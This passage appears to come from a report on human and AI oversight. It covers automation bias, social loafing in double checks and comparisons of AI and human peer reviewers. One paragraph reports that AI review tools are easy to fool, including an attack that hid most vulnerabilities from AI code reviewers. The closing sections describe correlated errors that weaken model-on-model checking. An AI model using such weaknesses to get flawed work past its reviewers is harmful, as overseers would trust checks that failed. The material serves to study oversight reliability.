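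In their 2000 flight-simulation experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the earlier point about the time and effort of checking, since accountability makes reviewers bear more of the loss from an error. An employer who holds reviewers accountable only for speed should not expect the same benefit.

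### Checks that could not have found the fault

Accountability gives people a reason to check, but a check can still fail. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in the 71 tasks where the coding agent had left a silent defect. In 65 of them, participants did more than run the required automatic check. They therefore made an extra effort in at least 37 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect.

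Many of these efforts were unlikely to succeed. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five cases they did not understand what that evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

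A relevant test can still miss the fault. In one task, the agent wrote a function to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed, while a test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero. To think of the second test, a participant had to consider how the code might be wrong instead of looking for more signs that it was right.

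Participants' improvement in the second half of the experiment supports this account. They made extra checks on 91% of tasks, compared with 92% in the first half, but recognised 54% of the defects, up from 31%. They may have learned where to look by seeing their earlier results.

Some participants did not know enough to judge the code. One accepted a solution after running the tests, having "understood the expected output but not all of the implementation". Less experienced programmers caught fewer defects but were not correspondingly less confident. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. These ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 on tasks where people caught the defect and 3.49 where they missed it. They were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally rated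 themselves highly did not check more than others.

### Over-trust is only part of the cause

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental and quantitative studies with 19,774 participants and found that a common explanation for automation bias, that people trust machines too much, is incomplete. Over-reliance also depended on people's expertise, their knowledge of AI, how their trust developed, how hard an answer was to verify and how complex any explanation was. Earlier reviews discussed in the paper put particular weight on mental overload. People are more likely to rely unduly on a system's output when it is harder to verify, even if they have no other task.

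Programmers may distrust an agent's code and accept it anyway because reading it would take all afternoon or because they cannot follow it. Telling them to be more sceptical will not make the code easier to judge. The students in the flight simulation knew that their aid was fallible, and they still made errors because of it. Their belief in the aid's superior judgement contributed to their commission errors, so trust does matter. Trust is less useful for explaining why someone who had the right test result misread it.

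Romeo and Conti treat complacency and automation bias as interchangeable, as some earlier reviews did. This makes it harder to tell which causes lead people to stop looking and which lead them to discount what they see. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, since training reduced only one kind of error in the crew experiment.

### When explanations help

Romeo and Conti found that explaining how a system reached its answer often makes the system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Technical or demanding explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Putting more effort into verification, by contrast, made people less likely to accept wrong recommendations.

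An explanation can help doctors when an AI is right and mislead them when it is wrong. In an experiment that Paul Yi and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2024, some doctors received "local" explanations, which point to the part of an image behind the advice, and others received "global" ones, which show how the system reaches its decisions in general. According to RSNA, when the AI was right, doctors with local explanations were 92.8% accurate, compared with 85.3% for those with global explanations. When the AI was wrong, they were 23.6% accurate, compared with 26.1%. Doctors with local explanations also spent less time considering the advice and were more likely to agree with it.

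On these averages, doctors' accuracy was 7.5 points higher with local explanations than with global ones when the AI's advice was right, and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong. Doctors would therefore make more correct diagnoses with local explanations whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. An organisation might still prefer global explanations if following wrong advice does far more harm than ignoring right advice. Neither kind protected doctors well against wrong advice, since about three in four diagnoses were wrong when the AI was wrong.

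Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, got a much better result from a similar kind of explanation. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with advice and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations one category up or down. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. Among the least experienced, the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. Deciding before they saw the advice was not enough to protect the radiologists. In a separate set of cases read that way, they abandoned a correct first answer 33.9% of the time without heatmaps.

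The radiologists saw the heatmaps only in the last round, after they had already read the scans twice, though at least a month separated the sessions. Half the scans showed cancer, a far higher share than in screening. The researchers had also altered the AI's recommendations, so if a heatmap still reflected the original analysis, it could have exposed the mismatch. An ordinary AI error might come with a heatmap that is wrong in the same way. These differences may explain why heatmaps helped here while local explanations slightly increased agreement with wrong advice in Yi's experiment, but neither study shows whether they do.

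Written reasoning can help too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

| Advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
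|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points |

Step-by-step reasoning may have helped radiologists more partly because the advice was correct more often. It was right in one more case than the bare diagnosis and three more than the first choice on the list. This is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because one extra case in 20 is only five percentage points, and radiologists given the reasoning did 7.2 points better than those given the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning let radiologists compare each step with what they knew and spot errors. The list of alternatives helped less even though it was slightly longer on average,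 so more text alone is not enough.

The gains from heatmaps and step-by-step reasoning fit the earlier finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when an answer is easy to verify. A radiologist can look at the area under a heatmap or notice that one step of an argument contradicts the scan. Someone without the relevant knowledge can judge only whether the explanation sounds plausible. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of ten readers and 100 chest cases in which greater expertise and confidence made readers less likely to accept a language model's incorrect suggestions.

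### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice. Much of the earlier research that Le and Kunz survey concerns AI aversion, the tendency to avoid automated systems even when they outperform people. Some customers thought an algorithm would overlook what was unusual about them. In other studies, one algorithm's failure made people less willing to rely on different algorithms. Romeo and Conti note that a system's first failure can damage trust especially badly.

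Aversion may also affect breast screening. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) examined women whom radiologists called back after discussing their scans together. Cancer was more common among the women flagged by AI than among those flagged by a radiologist. The radiologists may have required stronger evidence to act on the AI's flags, in which case they may have dismissed some correct ones. Another possibility is that the AI's flags were more accurate.

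Reliance should therefore match how accurate the system is. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of right ones that the reviewer accepts, and *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, then

share of correct decisions = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of right recommendations and corrects 40% of wrong ones, and that every right recommendation he or she rejects leads to a wrong decision. The results for 1,000 recommendations would be:

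| Recommendations that are right | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones corrected | Correct decisions with the reviewer | Correct decisions if everyone follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 35 | 120 | 785 | 700 |
| 900 | 45 | 40 | 895 | 900 |
| 990 | about 50 | 4 | about 944 | 990 |

The same reviewer greatly improves the weakest system and makes the strongest one worse. The reviewer breaks even when the system is right about 89% of the time. Above that, a general instruction to be more sceptical could easily lower accuracy, because the reviewer has many more right recommendations to reject than wrong ones to correct. This count treats all errors as equal, though. If the 40 corrections in the middle row each prevent a missed cancer, and the 45 mistaken rejections each lead to an unnecessary second scan, the reviewer is still worth having.

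## Why two checkers catch less than the arithmetic promises

Organisations that cannot rely on one checker often add another. Two radiologists read the same mammogram, two nurses check the same dose, and a programmer reviews code that an AI reviewer has already read. Engineers call this redundancy, and its purpose is to let one checker catch what another misses. Unlike a brake circuit, which performs the same whether or not the car has a spare, people may check differently when they know that somebody else is checking too.

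### The ideal case

Suppose a checker catches 70% of faults and misses 30%, and a second, equally good checker examines the same items. If their misses are independent, meaning that one checker's miss doesn't change the chance that the other misses the same fault, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of faults, and together they catch 91%. A third independent checker reduces the misses to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%, so the three catch 97.3%. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) uses these figures to show what redundancy could achieve in theory.

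If each checker catches a share *p* of the faults, the second one adds *p*(1 − *p*). This gain is largest when the individual checkers are mediocre. It is 25 percentage points when *p* is 50% and 21 points when *p* is 70%, but less than 5 points when *p* is 95%.

All this assumes that one checker's flag is enough to stop an item. If both had to agree, the pair would catch only 49% of faults. But when one flag is enough, false alarms also add up. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with five faults, one check caught four faults and flagged about 50 sound items. Two such checks, if independent, would catch 4.8 faults on average and flag about 97 sound items.

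### Overlapping misses and reduced effort

Checkers are seldom independent. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of faults that the first and second checkers miss, and let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. Then

share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The probability that both checkers miss a fault is *m*₁*m*₂ if their misses are independent. Otherwise, it is that product plus the covariance of their misses. If each fault counts as 1 when missed and 0 when caught, the scores of a checker with miss rate *m* have a standard deviation of √(*m*(1 − *m*)). The covariance is the correlation between the two checkers' scores multiplied by both standard deviations.

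If two checkers each miss 30% of faults (*m*₁ = *m*₂ = 0.3) and the correlation between their misses is *ρ* = 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of faults. The pair therefore catches 80.5%, instead of the 91% it would catch if the misses were independent. The second checker catches 70% of all faults, but only 35% of those that the first one missed.

Two people who never meet can still make correlated errors, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose half the faults are easy and each checker misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 55%. Each checker then misses 30% overall. If their errors were fully independent, together they would miss 9% of faults and catch 91%. But if their errors are independent only within each half, together they miss 15.25%, a correlation of about 0.3. AI models can share blind spots too, which matters when one model checks another's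 work. The correlation can also be negative if the checkers are good at finding different kinds of fault, in which case the pair catches more than 91%.

Reduced effort also lowers the catch rate, even if the two checkers still miss faults independently. If the first checker misses 30% of faults and the second relaxes and misses 50%, the pair misses 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% and catches 85%.

| First checker catches | Second checker catches | Correlation of misses | Pair catches |
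|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 91% |
| 70% | 70% | 0.5 | 80.5% |
| 70% | 50% | 0 | 85% |
| 70% | 50% | 0.5 | 73.5% |

In the last row, the second checker adds only 3.5 points. The pair's score alone is not enough to explain a shortfall. A pair that catches 80.5% could be two good checkers who tend to miss the same errors, or one good checker and one who independently catches just 35%. The first problem calls for checkers with different training or information, while the second calls for finding out why one checker does so little. Experiments on redundancy therefore have to measure what each person does.

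### Social loafing in a simulated control room

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when sharing it with others than when doing it alone. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. According to research that Cymek reviews, people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when partners duplicate each other's work. Double checks often meet all these conditions. But people sometimes work harder with others, for example to outdo a partner or to make up for a weak one.

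The two-person crews in the flight simulation described earlier made as many automation errors as people working alone, but the experimenters did not measure how much each crew member checked. Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, has since measured this with several colleagues in a series of experiments.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, nearly all students, do three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant: order chemicals, change coolant and monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to open two readings and compare them with the diagnosis. Some did everything alone. The experimenters told the others that a partner at the next workstation shared the monitoring, and that only the pair's joint result would count.

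People working alone fully verified an average of 112.3 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner verified 84.6, about 25% fewer. Counting diagnoses verified by at least one partner, pairs averaged 125.0, which was not significantly better than one person alone. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. Loafing eliminated about half of the expected gain. The rest of the gain may have been real, since such a small experiment could easily fail to detect it. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how many diagnoses people checked rather than how many faults they caught.

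Cymek then tested whether loafing made people miss failures. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected individual feedback after the experiment, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and together they found more failures. The loss evidently depended on whether people thought anyone would see their own results, not just on sharing the task.

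A 25% loss alone is too small to cancel the benefit of a second checker. If a lone person catches 70% of failures and each member of a pair catches 52.5%, an independent pair still catches 77%. The advantage disappears only if a lone person catches about 89% or more. The missing advantage therefore suggests that lone participants did very well, partners missed the same failures, or the benefit was too small for the experiment to detect. The first explanation is plausible because lone operators in earlier experiments of this kind scored near the maximum.

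### When the second checker sees the first result

In those experiments, partners monitored the same system at the same time. In many real reviews, one person checks after another, and the second may or may not see what the first decided. If the second checker doesn't see it, the check is called a blinded double check.

*Sequential human redundancy* (Cymek and Manzey, 2022) compared the two arrangements in another simulated chemical plant, where people did quality control alongside other tasks. With blinded checks, neither person loafed. When second checkers saw the verdicts of a highly reliable first checker, they verified much less and missed more defects. They did not put the effort they saved into their other tasks. Pairs still found more defects than individuals under both arrangements.

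The first checker's actual performance seems to matter more than their reputation. Cymek describes an older experiment in which people proofread a document that someone else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader had been highly reliable, but not if the first reader had been less reliable. In a study of ultrasonic images of copper parts, experimenters told some second inspectors that their colleague was highly experienced. These inspectors found as many flaws as those who weren't told this, probably because both groups could see that the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws.

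Cymek then removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 images of mammogram-like noise for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. A tenth of the images contained an E. Each image was blurred except in a small rectangle that participants moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of it they inspected and for how long. A coloured frame put them under mild time pressure.

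The first experiment, with 60 people in the final analysis, used blinded checks. In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The experimenters had scripted these marks to be right for the first three blocks of 80 images and to miss all nine targets in the last block. The table gives the average number of targets found, out of nine per block.

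| | Blinded (average of four blocks) | Nonblinded (last block) |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 3.58 (40%) | 3.21 (36%) |
| First inspector | 4.47 (50%) | 4.00 (44%) |
| Second inspector | 4.10 (46%) | 3.05 (34%) |
| Pair | 6.38 (71%) | 6.06 (67%) |
| Two independent people with the solo score | 5.7 (64%) | 5.3 (59%) |

Pairs clearly beat individuals in both experiments, and did slightly better than the arithmetic predicts for two people with the solo detection rate. The blinded pairs did so because each member found somewhat more targets than people working alone, though the difference was not significant. Two independent inspectors with the members' detection rates would have found about 73% of the targets, and the pairs found 71%, which implies a correlation of only about 0.07 between the members' misses.

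Second inspectors who saw marks spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. By the strict definition, the second inspectors did not loaf, because they worked about as hard as people working alone. First inspectors may have worked harder because they expected a partner to see their marks. Second inspectors also raised far fewer false alarms over the whole experiment: 0.42, compared with 1.58 for people working alone and 3.84 for first inspectors. They seem to have become more reluctant to add their own marks.

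The pairs in these experiments were partly artificial. The workstations were not connected, and Cymek combined the partners' results afterwards. Real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets, while the scripted partner found all of them until the last block. In a real pair, second inspectors would have seen that their partner missed many targets, and might have searched harder. They might also have focused on the partner's marks and neglected other parts of the image. The pairs' nearly equal scores therefore don't establish that blinded and nonblinded checks work equally well in practice.

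Pairs also spent about twice as long on each image as one person did and raised about two to three times as many false alarms. Cymek did not test whether one person with twice the time could match a pair, which a manager would want to know before deciding whether to hire a second reviewer.

Evidence from other settings mostly favours keeping the checks separate. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), a study with 198 participants, found that pairs identified misrouted trains more accurately when they checked independently than when they checked together. Cymek cites a Dutch breast-screening study in which blinded reading found slightly more cancers than nonblinded reading but also produced slightly more false alarms.

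Hospitals rarely manage this separation. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* cites observations in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks of medicines, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks brought no significant reduction in medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called such checks "performative at best". One nurse saw little point in rechecking an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Yet the signature would suggest to anyone reading the chart that two people had examined the dose.

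McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare and found none in which two people detected errors better than one. Cymek's 2024 experiments suggest that two people can do better. Participants had a single task and missed most of the targets when alone, which left many for a second person to find. In monitoring tasks where one diligent person can verify nearly everything, even a fully motivated partner can add little.

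### Looking without seeing

The first checker may also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards, again by moving a small sharp window over a blurred image. Twenty-two worked alone. The other 20 received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected, with defects marked in red, but the experimenters had scripted the marks. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks and missed 5 of the 24 in the last, for an overall rate of 94.8%.

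People following the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups uncovered around 90% of the images and took similar amounts of time, although the researchers had expected the robot's partners to search less of each board or to search faster. Both groups also said that they had tried hard and felt responsible for the result.

The researchers suggest that the robot's partners kept moving the window over the board but paid less attention to what it revealed. Other studies have reported something similar. In one, pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. If the researchers are right, an employer could not detect the drop in attention by recording how long reviewers spend on a file or how far they scroll.

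The experiment did not measure attention directly, though, so we can only infer from the missed defects that people looked without seeing. The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result. People working alone came across 24 defects in every block, but the robot's partners had gone through three blocks without finding one that was not already marked. They may have stopped expecting any, as radiologists do when cancers are rare, even if they did not feel that they had a teammate. They may also have demanded stronger evidence before adding a mark, as the second inspectors did in the 2024 study. A comparison group that searched unmarked boards with equally few defects would help separate these explanations from social loafing.

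The robot and a person together still did much better than a person alone. People working alone found about 80% of all defects, while the combination found about 98%, assuming the person left the robot's correct marks in place. But the person was there to catch the robot's misses, and an average of 1.7 defects got past both. If the person had been as alert as someone working alone, the average would have been 0.8.

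*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, extends the idea to people who follow an AI system's recommendations because they are reluctant to analyse them. Le and Kunz found that people skip validation when they are not accountable for it, which is consistent with this explanation but also with other causes of over-reliance.

Most participants in the Berlin studies were students or young adults doing an unfamiliar task for an hour or two. They knew that researchers would analyse their behaviour, which tends to suppress loafing, so the effect may be larger at work. But missing a letter or a scratch harmed nobody, and a radiologist may loaf less because a mistake could harm a patient. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek called the laboratory setting the main limitation and said the next step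 was to test skilled workers in real workplaces.

### Can an extra checker make things worse?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding safeguards can reduce safety. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he warned against responding to the attacks of September 11, 2001 simply by posting more guards at nuclear sites. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his three reasons at length.

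One reason is common-mode error, in which a single fault disables every safeguard. A spare aircraft engine can keep a plane flying if another fails, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. Boeing judged that two modern engines were safer than three or more on its 777. Reviewers can likewise share a source of error. On the *Royal Majesty*, the paper plot and the electronic map both relied on the same GPS.

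Sagan's second reason is social shirking, his term for loafing. He illustrated it with a model in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the outcome depends heavily on this assumption. If each new guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the guards' combined effectiveness never collapses. If the reduction is 5%, their combined effectiveness climbs to nearly 100%.

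| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% per extra guard | Each loses 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even in Sagan's version, two guards are better than one, and total effectiveness falls below a single guard's only when there are five. Bunn noted that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is, and that adding guards can also raise effectiveness. Guards who expect to be outnumbered may run away, while a larger force may stand and fight.

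The Berlin experiments supply some of the missing data for pairs. The loss per person ranged from about 25% in the control-room tasks to nothing measurable in the blinded letter search. With a 25% loss, two guards in Bunn's version of the model would still be 81% effective together. None of these experiments found that a pair did significantly worse than one person. The results so far suggest that a second checker may be a waste of money, but not that adding one lets more faults through. The experiments didn't test groups of three or more, in which loafing could be worse.

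*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a generic security system and similarly found that shirking made extra guards less efficient and worsened common-mode errors. Those errors, rather than shirking itself, made added guards reduce security.

Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. He applied this to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after two rubber O-rings sealing a booster joint failed. Managers at the booster's manufacturer at first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second O-ring backed up the first, but the cold stiffened both rings. Other explanations of the decision emphasize pressure to launch on time or a gradual acceptance of risk within NASA's own rules, so the case does not prove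 that redundancy was to blame.

The Berlin experiments could not detect overcompensation, because the experimenters fixed the number of faults in advance. At work, an author who expects two reviewers may take less care. Suppose the author makes 10 faults and one reviewer catches 70% of them, so that three get through. With two independent reviewers, the author would have to make more than 33 faults before more than three got through. If the reviewers tended to miss the same faults, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, just over 15 would be enough.

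## What AI reviewers catch and miss compared with people

An AI reviewer can replace one or both of two human checkers. How much the work suffers depends on which faults the AI misses and whether anyone else would catch them. Scientific peer review allows the most direct comparisons, because people and AI systems can review the same manuscript and a third party can judge both reviews.

### Reviews judged side by side

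King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, set out to compare AI with good human reviewers rather than hurried ones. They used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to journals. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers under the same instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews of each paper.

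*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) compares AI and human reviews in pairs. Three former journal editors, who did not know that an AI had written one review in each pair, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, and GPT-5.5 chose it every time. False statements about the papers were roughly three times as common in the human reviews, and none of the AI reviews cited an invented source.

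The computational biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that an AI judge may favour an AI review because AI models think alike. He also objects that the editors could not judge the reviews' scientific depth because they had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. King and Worthington had anticipated the first objection by choosing a judge from a different company and rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews still won. Rewriting removes a preference for AI prose, but the two models could still favour the same kinds of criticism. The editors' choices are better evidence against this objection, though their 30 judgements covered only ten pairs of reviews. On the second objection, Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a later check in which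 GPT-5.5 had the full manuscript. It preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, but this doesn't show whether the editors could judge scientific depth.

The study also covers only half of a reviewer's job, because RapidPeer reviewers give advice but cannot block a paper. King and Worthington did not measure whether the advice improved the papers. Li notes that no study has tested AI reviews in a normal journal cycle, where authors must answer every point. He has seen an AI raise more than 30 points on one paper.

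Other comparisons from 2026 are mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 papers at the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. But in *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), two editors rated AI reviews of 40 cardiology manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews were AI-written.

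### Criticisms judged one by one

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, avoided some of these problems by asking 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers in their own fields. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

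| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant. The researchers limited each AI to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine, so the limit may have kept minor points out of the AI reviews. Unlike the humans, the AI reviewers knew too little about the methods of particular subfields, lost track of long papers with many supplementary files, and made too much of small problems.

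King and Worthington found fewer incorrect claims in AI reviews than in human ones, which seems to conflict with the middle column. This could be because they used a newer model, or because they compared it with all the human reviewers rather than the best one for each paper.

Readers made similar complaints after the largest deployment so far. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, a major AI conference, added one labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. The system wrote all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 each. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewer. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, people rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The widest margin was for identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But they also thought AI reviews were more likely to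 dwell on minor issues and make technical errors. The most frequent complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

Among the reviewers and senior committee members who answered, 47% agreed that the AI review found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. An AI review can therefore find many real errors and still have little effect on whether the conference accepts a paper.

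*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares review scores with decisions at another conference, ICLR 2026, for 1,850 papers that had at least two human reviews and two classed as AI-written. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 80% of the time and the higher average AI score about 75% of the time. With all the reviews combined, the figure was 88%. The gap between human and AI scores doesn't prove that people judged the papers better, because the decision-makers may have given more weight to human reviews. The Stanford computer scientist James Zou also thinks AI is good at spotting gaps but that judgement calls still need people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026).

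### Planted errors

Some researchers plant errors in papers and count how many each reviewer finds, because readers can prefer a review that missed a paper's worst mistake.

In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers read clinical trial papers without knowing that the researchers had planted methodological errors in them. An October 2026 preprint extended the test to 15 language models. Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that the human reviewers found 27% of the errors, while the models found between 53% and 96%, with Claude Opus 5.5 finding the most. The 2008 papers may have been in the models' training data, but detection reached 99% on newer papers, so memory is unlikely to explain the result. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* similarly reports that human reviewers found an average of three out of nine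 significant planted errors, and that nearly a quarter found at most one.

Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but says this test has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. One difference is that a planted error has a definite answer, while the most important question about a paper may be whether it was worth writing. Biswas and colleagues tried to test both kinds of judgement. They had an AI plant 783 faults in published conference papers, including plain mistakes and overstated or misplaced claims about a paper's significance. Another AI then judged whether each review had caught the fault.

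| Kind of fault | One simple prompt | Full AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation of results | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The full system examined each of these aspects in a separate step and then criticised its own draft. It did much better than a simple prompt but still missed more than half of the faults in significance. The significance step caught 53% of them, so the system left some of the faults it had found out of its final review. No people took this test, and they might have missed as many.

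AI reviewers also catch accidental errors more easily than deliberate deception. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) describes an AI review system that was good at detecting contradictions planted in conference papers but remained vulnerable to manipulation. The *Science News* article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about such tools. AI code reviewers have the same weakness. *Trusting the Tool* cites an attack that hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems in production use, but also a study in which a simpler kind of deception had no significant effect on leading models. A high score on planted mistakes does not measure resistance to deception, so an organisation that replaces its human reviewers should test the AI against people who are trying to get bad work past it.

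### When models make the same mistakes

Many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, according to *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger. He reports that AI checks for counterexamples to the claims in mathematics preprints found major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from before August 2026 and minor errors in 30%. In 137 papers from August and September, the checks found major errors in 1.5% and minor errors in 16%.

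If authors' own use of AI explains this drop, it is a real benefit. But the later group contained only two papers with major errors, so the drop may be partly due to chance. The count may also exaggerate the improvement, because an author's AI and the checker's AI may miss the same mistakes. Authors would then correct only errors that the later check could have found, and the rest would go uncounted.

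Models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or of similar size agreed more. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025), cited in that paper, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

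These percentages differ from the correlation in the earlier formula for joint misses, which measures whether two checkers fail on the same items. Both matter when one model writes and another checks by working out its own answer, because an error gets through only if the checker also fails on that item and gives the same wrong answer. Suppose the writer gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the checker also gets half of those wrong because they are hard. If the checker gives the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, it passes 200 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 60 errors. If it instead failed independently on 20% of the questions and chose at random among three wrong options, it would pass only about 13.

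Kim, Garg and colleagues found a related distortion when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. A weaker AI reviewer may therefore pass some bad work and block good work from a stronger author.

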